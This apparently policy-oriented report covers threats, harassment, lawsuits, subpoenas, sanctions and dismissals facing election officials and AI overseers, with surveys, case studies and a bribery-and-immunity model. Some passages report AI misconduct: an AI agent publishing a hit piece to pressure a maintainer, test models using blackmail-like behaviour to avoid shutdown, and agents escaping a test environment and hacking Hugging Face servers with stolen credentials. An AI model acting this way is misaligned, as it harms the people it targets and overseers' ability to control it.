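
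### Home addresses and buildings

Few officials reported threats at home, but many feared them. In 2024, 39% were concerned about doxing, the publication of someone's personal information to threaten their safety, and 21% were concerned about swatting, in which a hoax emergency call sends armed police to the victim's house.

One response is to remove home addresses from public records. In the US, the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act of 2022 lets federal judges ask government agencies and websites to take down such information. Congress passed it after a gunman killed a judge's son at the family home. Removal is never complete, since an address can survive in old copies of property records or a relative's social media post. Most of the work is finding each copy and checking that it has not reappeared. It is hard to measure how many attacks this prevents, but an office can reasonably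 do it when someone joins, because removing an address after a threat may be too late.

Election offices have tried many forms of physical protection. The Brennan Center's *Poll of Election Officials Finds Concerns About Safety, Political Interference* mentions bullet-resistant glass in Tallahassee, active-shooter drills in Arizona and de-escalation training in Michigan. Two counties planned to move their election offices to safer buildings. Michigan and Georgia let poll workers alert an election official, the secretary of state's office and the police with one text message.

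Congress approved $55 million for election security in 2024. An equal split among the 8,760 officials on the Brennan Center's 2026 list would have given each about $6,300, which might pay for cameras and better locks but not for a guard. The money also had to cover cybersecurity.

Free expert advice can help an office spend such a sum well. *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026) reports that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA carried out more than 1,300 physical security assessments for local election offices in 2023 and 2024. The government has since cut CISA's election work heavily, and 75% of officials in the 2026 survey said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to compensate. An AI oversight body that relies on another agency for security could lose that help in the same way.

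In 2024, 86% of the 94 officials who reported additional funding said it had made them feel safer, as did 74% of the 114 who reported new state laws to protect election workers. Both groups are small, and the figures don't measure whether officials were actually safer. But feeling safer may keep people in the job and willing to make unpopular decisions.

### Working with the police

CSSE recommends that election offices and the police take five steps: meet, share information, agree on roles, plan and practise. Many offices do not complete all five. By 2024, 52% of officials had exchanged contact details with the police since the 2020 elections, 33% had developed a joint plan for responding to incidents, and only 10% had practised such plans.

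The Brennan Center's *Preparation Kept Bomb Threats from Disrupting the 2024 Elections* (2025) counts at least 227 bomb threats on Election Day 2024 and in the days after, and credits preparation for keeping disruption to voting low. Georgia had held regional exercises in which police and election officials rehearsed their response to a bomb threat. Clayton County then received several threats and, unlike some other jurisdictions, did not close any polling places. Its elections director called the training critical. This is encouraging but weak evidence that preparation works, because nobody compared prepared counties with similar unprepared ones, and a hoax causes less damage than a bomb however well an office has prepared.

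Election and police groups jointly recommend guarding against swatting by entering officials' home addresses in the emergency dispatch system, so that a call about one of those homes alerts the operator and the responding officers. This creates a new list of the addresses that the office is trying to remove from public view, so the office should ask who can see the list and whether the system records each search.

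Neal Kelley, a former chair of CSSE, told Congress that the mere presence of police officers at polling places can intimidate voters. In AI oversight, a visible police presence at a meeting with a developer could suggest that the office regards the company as dangerous. Preparation can take place out of sight and mainly requires staff time. A half-day exercise for all 40 staff of the example office would take 160 working hours.

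### How few reports lead to charges

Threatened officials can rely on prosecution less than on any other measure. The table combines figures from the Justice Department and from *DOJ task force, formed in 2021 to fight election threats* (Romero and Charalambous, 2024).

| Source of reports | Reports | Investigations | Prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal task force, first year | Over 1,000 | Fewer than 5 per 100 reports | 4, plus 1 it joined |
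| Federal task force, 2021 to September 2024 | Over 2,000 | 100 | 20 people charged, 15 convicted |
| Colorado secretary of state's office, January 2023 to September 2024 | 1,140 | 13 | 1 |

Nationally, about one report in 100 led to charges, and in Colorado fewer than one in 1,000 did. These ratios make the system look somewhat worse than it is, since one persistent sender can account for many reports. But most of the gap between reports and charges comes from the law. The US Constitution protects a great deal of offensive speech, so prosecutors have to prove that a statement was a true threat. Since a 2023 Supreme Court decision, they also have to prove that the speaker had some awareness of how it would come across. The law professor Eugene Volokh cites the example "We're going to take you out", which could mean killing an official or voting her out of office. A Nevada jury acquitted a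 man who had allegedly told the secretary of state's office that its staff were all going to die.

Even successful cases are slow. Some officials told Romero and Charalambous that charges came two or three years after the threat, when the decision it concerned was long past.

Enforcement also depends on who is in power. Raw Story's *Risks of violent election threats skyrocket as Trump DOJ 'dismantles' protections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that the task force appears to be dormant. A former election security chief in Oregon said it had brought no new cases. When the Guardian asked about it, the Justice Department did not answer directly and pointed to its prosecutions of foreign nationals for election fraud and identity theft. The powder letters case a month later shows that federal authorities will still pursue some threats, at least when one person is suspected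 of sending hundreds.

It is unclear how much prosecution deters harassment. A would-be harasser who knew these figures would have little to fear, but few people know them, and a well-publicised conviction could have more influence than one would expect from the average. An oversight body should report serious threats and give prosecutors a good record of events, but plan its security as if no charges will follow.

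### Threats to people who work on or oversee AI

The evidence on AI consists of individual cases, so it can show what kinds of threats occur but not how common they are.

In the most serious recent case, in April 2026, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting a gate alight. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Authorities say he had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Court documents show that he had written about "our impending extinction" (quoted in Fortune, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). The charges include the attempted murder of both Altman and a security guard, and gunfire hit the house within days (Barr, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov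 cocktail*, 2026).

The case matters for overseers even though Altman is not one. A fire at a company's headquarters would endanger its safety staff too. An evaluator who blocks a model may anger its users and investors, but the alleged motive here was fear of AI, so one who approves a powerful model might also attract hostility from people who think nobody should have built it. A security plan that covers only pressure from the industry would miss that hostility.

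Public regulators attract hostility too. Julie Inman Grant enforces Australia's online safety law as eSafety Commissioner and, like election officials, is publicly associated with her decisions. She said that her 2024 dispute with Elon Musk's platform X led to death threats against her and the publication of personal details about her family.

The same is true of legislators who sponsor AI bills and local officials who vote on data centres. Evidence about elected officials in general is therefore relevant to them, although it does not identify AI as a cause. *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a New York Times investigation that found thousands of violent threats to US elected officials between 2024 and August 2026. *Rise in local election abuse prompts call for stronger protections* (Lepone, 2026) reports that abuse and intimidation of local election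 candidates in the UK rose by 34% in a year.

AI oversight bodies could cheaply produce better figures on threats and harassment by asking their staff the same questions each year. The questions should cover the past 12 months instead of a whole career, and the bodies should publish pooled results so that no small office has to reveal its own.

### Harassment produced by AI

AI makes several steps of a harassment campaign faster and easier. Writing 200 different abusive messages to an evaluator, at five minutes each, takes a person almost 17 hours. A language model can write them in minutes and vary the wording to get past filters that look for copies. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can search for the target's employer, family and past statements. Image generators can show a real person in a scene that never happened, such as an evaluator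 taking an envelope from a lobbyist. In the worked example of the previous section, halving the cost of punishing an official lowers the smallest prize worth an attempt from 25 to 16.7.

In the 2026 survey, 63% of election officials were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, but this figure measures concern, not incidents.

In one well-known case, an AI agent apparently attacked someone for a decision he had made. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts, and helps decide which changes go into it. In February 2026 he closed a request from an account called MJ Rathbun, which presented itself as an AI agent. Mossdorf's *WTF* recounts that by the next day he was dealing with a hostile blog post about himself. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent had researched his background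 and attacked his character. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code because of who wrote it, not because anything was wrong with it.

Shambaugh says in his account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), that the agent acted autonomously, that its owner was unknown and that it was trying to shame him into accepting its changes. Outsiders should be more careful about the word "autonomously", because someone may have told the agent to write the post, or written part of it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent and points out that Moltbook, a social network for such agents, contained a lot of human activity presented as impressive AI behaviour.

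Because it was unclear who was responsible, Shambaugh could not complain to an employer or sue anyone, and a threat of prosecution is useless against an owner whom nobody can find. The news site Ars Technica then made matters worse by publishing an article about the case that it had to withdraw because it contained quotations that AI had invented.

Models under test have also used blackmail-like behaviour to avoid being shut down, according to The Decoder.

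The log should count senders and campaigns as well as messages, because 2,000 automated emails may come from one person. A colleague or a filter should read hostile messages first so that the target doesn't have to, though someone must check what the filter discards in case it includes a credible threat. Managers should tell staff in advance that an unverified image or anonymous article will not affect their contract. Someone also has to be ready to publish a short correction before other outlets repeat the false version.

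Automated requests for information may be harder to handle than abuse. In 2024, 62% of election officials were concerned about harassment through bad-faith requests. AI can draft hundreds of plausible requests, and a public body usually has to answer each one. If it ignored them, it would also ignore citizens with real questions.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

The most important warning sign is that people stop reporting. In 2024, 45% of election officials who had received threats had not told the police. In 2025, nearly two in five threats still went unreported. Amy Cohen, who heads the National Association of State Election Directors, told Romero and Charalambous that many officials had come to see reporting as "pointless" because they never knew whether anyone was investigating, or why an investigation had not gone ahead.

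An office can answer its own staff even if it cannot stop the police from dropping a case. It might promise to tell everyone who makes an entry, within two working days, what the assessor concluded and what will happen next. If those replies start to arrive late, staff will probably soon make fewer entries.

A fall in entries could therefore mean fewer threats or less reporting, and the office can tell which only by comparing the log with another source. Suppose ten people in the example office say in an anonymous survey that they received a threat or abusive message in the past year, but only four made entries in the log. Six people didn't record what happened, and a manager who looked only at the log would think the problem was less than half its true size. A rise in entries after the office introduces the log is usually a good sign, because it suggests that more people are reporting what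 happens to them.

Who reports also matters. If lawyers make entries and junior evaluators do not, the juniors may fear that a record of threats will make them look weak or troublesome. If nobody records pressure from a manager or a government department, the reason may be that the manager or department can read the log. An independent person, such as an outside lawyer, should hold a copy and accept reports directly.

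In 2025, one in seven election officials felt not at all prepared for a bomb threat, and about one in five felt not at all prepared for swatting. Preparations can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because police contacts change jobs and dispatch systems keep the addresses of people who have moved. Calling each emergency contact twice a year would take little time and reveal some of these problems.

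An empty log can also mean that staff are giving in to threats, as the model of threats in the previous section implies. An office should check whether decisions change after a serious threat, and whether staff ask to leave the cases of a particular developer. If an evaluator who used to object to one release in five objects to one in twenty after someone posts her address, a colleague should review her recent cases with her to find out why. She may have had models with fewer problems, since chance can produce such a change when the numbers are small.

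## Preparing for lawsuits, subpoenas and sanctions

An office can leave an abusive email unanswered, but it has to respond to a lawsuit or a subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence). A court may rule against a defendant who ignores a lawsuit. Most legal pressure is lawful, so the police will not help with it. An oversight body's defences should let courts hear real complaints without ruining the people who have to answer them.

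### How a failed lawsuit does damage

In the US each side normally pays its own lawyers, so defendants who win can still end up paying for their whole defence. Many other countries make the loser pay much of the winner's legal costs, but the winner usually has to pay them upfront.

Demands for documents use up staff time. Suppose a subpoena asks the example office for a year of its 24 evaluators' messages about one developer. If each evaluator handles 40 messages a day for 220 working days, the office has to search 211,200 messages. If one in ten mentions the developer, someone must check 21,120 messages for legal advice and other companies' trade secrets. At a minute each, that takes 352 hours, about nine weeks of one lawyer's time. An AI model can do much of the sorting, but the office remains responsible for any secret that is disclosed.

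A suit against an official personally can put her savings and home at risk, whereas a suit against her "in her official capacity" is in effect a suit against the office. On 27 October 2026, a week before the midterms, a county Republican party and its chairman sued Christy Benge, who runs elections in Potter County, Texas. They argued that voters have a right to an accurate count, and later asked for a hand count of all federal ballots before final certification. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed the case on 24 November but left the claimants free to try again. The suit named Benge only in her official capacity, but her lawyers still had to file two motions to dismiss in four weeks, and the court's file grew to 88 entries while Texas was completing its count.

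Colleagues who watch such a case may avoid similar work. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people hold back from lawful speech or action because they have seen someone else suffer for it.

### Scientology and the US tax authority

In 1967 the US Internal Revenue Service argued that the main Scientology church should lose its tax exemption because it was a business that enriched its officials. The church and its members eventually responded with more than 2,000 lawsuits, according to The Seattle Times' *Scientologists' Deal With IRS* (1997). The church filed about 200 of them and individual Scientologists, who demanded tax deductions for their contributions, filed about 2,300, according to a St. Petersburg Times investigation quoted by Religion News Service.

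The Church of Scientology said it was seeking proof that the IRS had harassed it, and it had some grounds for suspicion. The Los Angeles Times' *Tax-Free Status OKd for Church of Scientology* reports that IRS agents had classified Scientology as "subversive", which a judge later found improper. But Scientologists had also bugged an IRS office, and 11 of their leaders went to prison for that and other crimes.

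The church also went after individual officials. In 1991 it sued 17 of them for $120 million, about $7 million each, alleging a conspiracy that had lasted 33 years. Private investigators looked into officials' personal lives. A documentary described by Fortune (2015) alleges that the church won its exemption through this campaign.

The Church of Scientology and the IRS settled in October 1993. The church paid $12.5 million and dropped its lawsuits, and the IRS gave 153 Scientology organisations tax-exempt status. The IRS also ended audits of 13 organisations and cancelled payroll taxes and penalties against some church entities and seven officials, according to Deseret News' *Paper outlines '93 details of church IRS settlement* (1997).

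An IRS spokesman said the agency had based its decision on extensive financial information from the church, but the lawsuits seem to have mattered too. The IRS had won the most important cases, including one in the Supreme Court in 1989, and a former commissioner was surprised that the agency then gave the church what it wanted. Mark Rathbun, who ran the church's campaign, later said that the suits had used up the agency's litigation budget before the end of at least one year. But Scientology groups had won some cases, so the IRS could reasonably have wanted to avoid many more years in court. The settlement shows that a litigant can offer to end its lawsuits as part of a bargain over a regulatory decision, though it does not prove that the IRS gave in on a question it had decided correctly.

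Legal protection for individual staff would not have prevented this, because the agency's leaders made the decision. The IRS analysts who worked on the settlement wrote that their chairman had told them not to consider the central questions in the dispute, which were whether the church was too commercial or unduly benefited its leaders. An AI regulator could require anyone who settles a case to publish reasons that address the original finding. It could also keep a separate fund for litigation, so that a flood of lawsuits doesn't reduce the money for inspections.

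### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Stanford University set up the Internet Observatory in 2019 to study the abuse of social media, including child exploitation and false information about elections. The Observatory and the University of Washington ran the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked rumours about the 2020 and 2022 elections and sometimes reported posts to the platforms. A related project studied rumours about COVID-19 vaccines.

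Critics saw this as censorship. A House of Representatives committee concluded that the partnership had worked with federal officials and social media companies to violate conservatives' right to free speech, according to National Review. In May 2023 America First Legal, run by the former Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued the researchers and their institutions on behalf of a news site's founder and a Louisiana activist. According to a news report on the organisation's website, it sued over the vaccine project's efforts against "disinformation".

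Two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries cost Stanford millions of dollars, according to a source quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford Marks a Dangerous Partisan* (2024). Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) reports that researchers spent significant time on lawsuits and congressional demands instead of their core work. A congressional committee's subpoena requests also covered students, and Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that the committee published their names.

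The observatory's founding director left in November 2023, and in June 2024 Stanford did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. The team shrank from eight people to three. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said that work on child safety and other harms would continue. The election partnership announced that it would not work on the 2024 election or any later one.

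The lawsuit went on for more than two years after DiResta left. In December 2024 the judge let the claimants demand documents, and on 1 July 2026 he dismissed the case. *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) quotes his finding that the documents had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for the claim that the projects coerced platforms to censor the claimants. One claimant appealed and lost on 24 November 2026. *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the appeal judges found no communication between the partnership and Facebook about that claimant. DiResta is an angry defendant, but she quotes the opinion at length on this point.

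The appeal court ruled that the claimant lacked standing because she had not shown that the defendants caused her injury. The ruling did not settle whether researchers should report posts to platforms at all, which people can reasonably disagree about.

In *terry doughty*, a collection of Techdirt posts about the judge, Masnick and Cushing (2026) argue that the suit silenced researchers before it failed. The suit probably contributed to their silence, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the congressional demands, the online attacks and the difficulty of raising money, which came at the same time. DiResta blames the attacks as a whole for the loss of her job.

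### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In early August 2025 OpenAI served Nathan Calvin with two subpoenas, one for him and one for Encode, the small AI policy nonprofit where he is general counsel (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Encode was then supporting SB 53, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. According to Calvin's account in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy came to his home, and OpenAI asked for his private messages with state legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

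OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from changing its nonprofit structure. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI wanted to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that delivery by a sheriff was standard and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). An OpenAI lawyer also said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

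This explains the questions about funding, and Calvin himself accepted that OpenAI could arguably have asked Encode about Musk in good faith. But it is a much weaker reason for demanding Calvin's messages with legislators about a bill that would regulate OpenAI.

At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. One was the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. An extract in the article describes Tyler Johnston as the group's founder and only employee, so nobody there was monitoring companies while he dealt with the subpoena. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news reports about the subpoena.

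Encode objected in writing and refused to hand over the private messages. In US federal cases, someone outside the dispute who receives a demand for documents has a short time to object like this, and the sender must then ask a judge to enforce the demand. A judge can also quash (cancel) a subpoena, as one did with subpoenas to Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank (Wittes, Bower and colleagues, 2026). An oversight body should therefore send every subpoena to a lawyer on the day it arrives, before anyone starts collecting documents. It must also stop deleting relevant files, because destroying them could strengthen a weak case against it.

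Staff can prepare by keeping all work messages in the office's systems. An evaluator who discusses a developer on her personal phone gives that developer's lawyers a reason to ask for the phone.

### Visa bans and sanctions

Governments can penalise overseers in other countries without going to court. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, saying the court had no authority over the US or Israel and had acted baselessly against both. By the end of that year the US had sanctioned eight of its judges and three of its prosecutors. The sanctions bar US companies from doing business with them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told Le Monde that US companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France.

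In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor American opinions. They included Thierry Breton, who had overseen digital regulation at the European Commission, and the heads of organisations that study or oppose online hatred and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, lived in the US with his family as a legal permanent resident. He sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. The other four lived abroad and had much less chance of challenging the decision in a US court.

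Staff at an AI regulator outside the US who fine American companies could lose their US visas and their accounts at US banks. The regulator can pay for lawyers, but it cannot restore a visa or make a bank reopen an account. It can reduce the damage by ensuring that salaries, email and work files don't all depend on companies from one foreign country, and by sending someone else to meetings that a barred official can't attend.

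### Employers' promises and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to pay someone's legal costs and any damages a court awards against them. It costs the employer little until a claim arrives. Stanford paid for DiResta's defence, and she is grateful, but this did not protect her job.

Her case also shows why an indemnity should continue after a person leaves. A good one covers subpoenas as well as lawsuits and pays lawyers as their bills arrive. If it only refunds costs at the end, the evaluator has to cover them herself for years. It should name any contractors, students and advisers it protects, because they are easy to leave out. Employers normally, and rightly, exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but the contract needs to say who decides whether it took place, because an evaluator has little protection if that decision belongs to an employer who wants to be rid of her.

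Public employees often have additional protection. In the US, when someone claims damages for harm an employee did in the course of the job, federal law usually makes the government the defendant instead. The protection doesn't cover claims that the employee violated the Constitution, so a claimant's lawyers may frame the case that way to sue the employee personally.

For a yearly premium, insurance can back a small nonprofit's indemnity, which would otherwise be worth very little. But many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and exclude disputes the buyer already knew about. Johnston's difficulty with insurers suggests that an evaluator should buy cover before publishing anything a developer is likely to contest.

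In many insurance policies, each dollar spent on lawyers reduces the amount left for damages. Some also limit what the insurer pays if the policyholder rejects a settlement the insurer recommends. Such a settlement might require an evaluator to withdraw a correct finding, so she should look for a policy that lets her refuse without losing cover.

### Laws against suits meant to silence

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit meant to punish someone for speaking on a public matter. Most US states have laws against them. Under California's law, a defendant can ask the court to throw out a claim about speech on a public issue, and the court will do so unless the claimant shows a probability of winning. The request pauses most demands for documents, and if the claim is thrown out, the claimant pays the defendant's legal fees.

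California's law helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Imran Ahmed runs. Elon Musk's platform X sued the center in July 2023, saying that it had collected data improperly and cost X advertising revenue. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that the suit was about punishing the defendants for their speech. X appealed. The dismissal took eight months, while the first ruling in DiResta's case took more than three years, but the two cases raised different claims, so the difference does not measure the law's effect.

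These laws have large gaps. State laws generally do not cover claims under federal law, such as the First Amendment claim against the Stanford researchers. Some federal appeals courts, including the one that covers Texas and Louisiana, also refuse to apply them. A claimant who can choose where to sue will avoid the states with strong protection. The EU adopted a similar directive in 2024, but it applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element and allows early dismissal only of claims that are manifestly unfounded. A developer with a weak but arguable claim that an evaluator broke a confidentiality agreement could probably avoid early dismissal.

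Early dismissal also requires someone to write and argue the request, so a defence is shorter but still costs money. It gives little help to someone subpoenaed in another person's lawsuit.

### Volunteer lawyers

The Election Official Legal Defense Network connects US election officials and workers with lawyers who advise or represent them without charge. A nonprofit founded it in 2021 after officials began to face threats, investigations and lawsuits over the 2020 election.

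AI evaluators could set up something similar fairly cheaply, since the main expense is a small staff to recruit lawyers and match them with cases. Finding lawyers might be harder than it was for elections, because many large law firms work for AI developers or hope to, and professional rules restrict them from acting against their own clients. A network would need to check for these conflicts in advance and include university clinics and small firms.

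Volunteer lawyers are best suited to the first weeks of a case, when somebody has to read a subpoena, write an objection or explain that a frightening letter has no legal force. A firm may be unwilling to work unpaid for three years, and free representation does not cover damages. A defence fund, which collects money from many donors, could take over and pay for longer cases. One expensive case can use up the money meant for other defendants, so the fund needs a spending limit per case and a rule for deciding which cases to accept.

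### Safe harbours for AI testing

An evaluator who tries to make a model give dangerous instructions may break the developer's terms of use. The developer could close her account or sue her. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to do either to people who test in good faith and follow stated rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it.

In 2024 a group of AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers make two such promises, one against legal action and one against closing researchers' accounts. The second matters because a developer can stop research by closing an account in a minute, without going to court. The group also suggested that independent reviewers, not the developer, decide who qualifies for access. Otherwise, a company could protect friendly testers and exclude the rest.

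A developer gives up very little by granting a safe harbour, which could save the evaluator from a lawsuit, but it binds only those who grant it. If a test reveals private data from a model's training material, the people whose data it is can still complain. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue under it. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a proposed exemption for research on AI bias and other harmful outputs.

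The promise needs to cover publication as well as testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes protecting only work within an agreed scope. An evaluator who found something alarming just outside that scope would then have to stay silent or risk legal action, so the agreement should specify whom she can tell.

### One lawsuit and a small evaluator's budget

DiResta says the suit against the Stanford researchers led to millions of dollars in legal fees over three and a half years. "Millions" means at least $2 million, so we use that figure here.

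A hypothetical evaluation company has ten staff and a budget of $2 million a year, of which $1.5 million goes to salaries and $500,000 to computing, rent and everything else. It has saved another $500,000 for emergencies. A lawsuit that cost $2 million over 42 months would cost about $48,000 a month. The savings would run out after ten and a half months, with more than two and a half years still to go. The company would then have to find $571,000 a year, which is almost four of its ten salaries.

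The table compares this with two protections. The insurance policy pays up to $1 million, including lawyers' fees, after the company has paid the first $50,000. The early dismissal comes after eight months.

| Course of the case | Cost to the company | Share of a year's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 42 months, no insurance | $2 million | 100% |
| 42 months, with insurance | $1 million | 50% |
| Dismissed after 8 months, no insurance | $381,000 | 19% |

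Only the early dismissal costs less than the company has saved. The real figures could differ, because legal fees vary over the course of a case, with the exchange of documents often the most expensive part, and because the suit against the Stanford researchers had several defendants with their own lawyers. A small company might find a cheaper lawyer, or one who works for free. But it would also lose staff time, which the table leaves out. If one manager spends half her time on the case and two evaluators each spend a day a week, the company loses nine-tenths of a full-time employee's work.

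A large developer could easily afford to spend $2 million on a lawsuit. In the model of threats described earlier, such a suit is a punishment that costs the sender little and the target a great deal. The evaluator's funders could change that by publicly promising to pay for its defence. A suit would then be less likely to silence the evaluator, so the developer would have less reason to bring one.

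### When immunity helps and when it protects corruption

A government can go further and give officials immunity, which prevents some or all legal action against them. Dal Bó and colleagues describe how Argentina considered this in 2002, when its banking system was collapsing and banks found it easy to sue the regulators who tried to discipline them. The central bank had two vacancies on its board. Its president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity, partly because he could not attract distinguished people without it. He resigned after Congress refused.

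Immunity also protects officials who take bribes. To work out which effect is stronger, the paper adds courts to its model of bribes and threats. As before, the official earns a wage w, and a pressure group offers a bribe b and threatens harm p, here a false accusation in court. Courts catch a share θ of the officials who take bribes and throw out the same share θ of false accusations. Immunity i runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

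Officials who take the bribe suffer a moral cost m and, if caught, lose both wage and bribe. On average they end up with

(w + b)[1 − θ(1 − i)] − m

Those who refuse keep their wage but suffer from any false accusation that the courts fail to throw out:

w − (1 − i)(1 − θ)p

Immunity improves both results. It makes corruption safer, and it makes honesty safer too. Setting the two equal gives the smallest bribe that an official will accept:

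b = {[θw − (1 − θ)p](1 − i) + m} / [1 − θ(1 − i)]

If θ is below p/(w + m + p), more immunity raises this bribe and makes corruption more expensive for the group. Above that point, more immunity makes corruption cheaper. Immunity would always help groups that could only bribe and always hinder groups that could only threaten.

Suppose w = 100, m = 40 and p = 50, so the turning point is 50/190, or about 26%. In the full model the group also adjusts its threat, but a fixed threat is enough to show the effect. The last column adds a narrower immunity, which the paper does not analyse. It blocks the false accusations but still lets the authorities prosecute bribery.

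| Share of bribe-takers caught and false accusations thrown out (θ) | Smallest bribe: no immunity | Complete immunity | Immunity from private lawsuits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 40 | 55.6 |
| 50% | 130 | 40 | 180 |
| 80% | 550 | 40 | 600 |

Complete immunity makes the official seven times as expensive to bribe when courts are weak, but far cheaper to bribe when courts are sound. The paper also finds that with sound courts, as long as the group stays active, more immunity attracts abler officials because they have less to fear. A country with sound courts may therefore have to choose between abler officials and less corruption.

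For an AI regulator, the narrower immunity looks better than either extreme. In the table it adds only 50 to the smallest bribe where courts are sound, but that figure depends on a false accusation doing no harm once a court throws it out, which the Stanford case shows is unrealistic. If courts catch 80% of bribe-takers but take so long over false accusations that the official suffers the full 50 every time, the smallest bribe is 350, and immunity from private lawsuits raises it to 600. This immunity therefore helps most where courts are accurate but slow and expensive, as they are in several of the countries where AI developers are based.

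The model leaves out careless and biased officials, and private lawsuits are one way to expose them. If people cannot sue an evaluator personally, they still need to be able to appeal against her decision and claim damages from the office. EU law works roughly this way. Staff of the European Commission, including its AI Office, have immunity from legal proceedings over their official acts, even after they leave. People who suffer damage can sue the EU instead. The Commission must lift the immunity when doing so would not harm the EU's interests, so it does not have to protect a corrupt official.

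The immunity covers officials and other staff, but an AI regulator should not assume that it also covers an outside evaluator working under contract. A developer that cannot sue the regulator's staff may sue the evaluator instead, so her contract needs its own indemnity.

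## Protecting overseers from dismissal and retaliation by their employer

An employer can dismiss an overseer and close her accounts in an afternoon without going to court. If she thinks that was unfair, she has to find a lawyer. Retaliation means punishing someone for a report or a finding, whether by dismissing her or by quieter means, such as giving her a worse assignment or not renewing her contract. But employers also dismiss overseers for good reasons, and outsiders often can't tell whether a dismissal was retaliation.

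### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on investigating a serious incident that OpenAI revealed in July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had got out of the environment in which they were being tested. With stolen credentials, they then hacked servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

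OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

The researchers gave their side on 8 October in social media posts and a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. The table combines the two.

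| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering; METR's technical contact | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Balesni | Testing models for misbehaviour; the Hugging Face investigation; agreements between companies to keep models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed |
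| Wang | Co-leading the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and that a security guard then walked him out. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while the Hugging Face investigation was under way. They deny leaking the material for an article in The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

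OpenAI gives a different account. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). On 9 October it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

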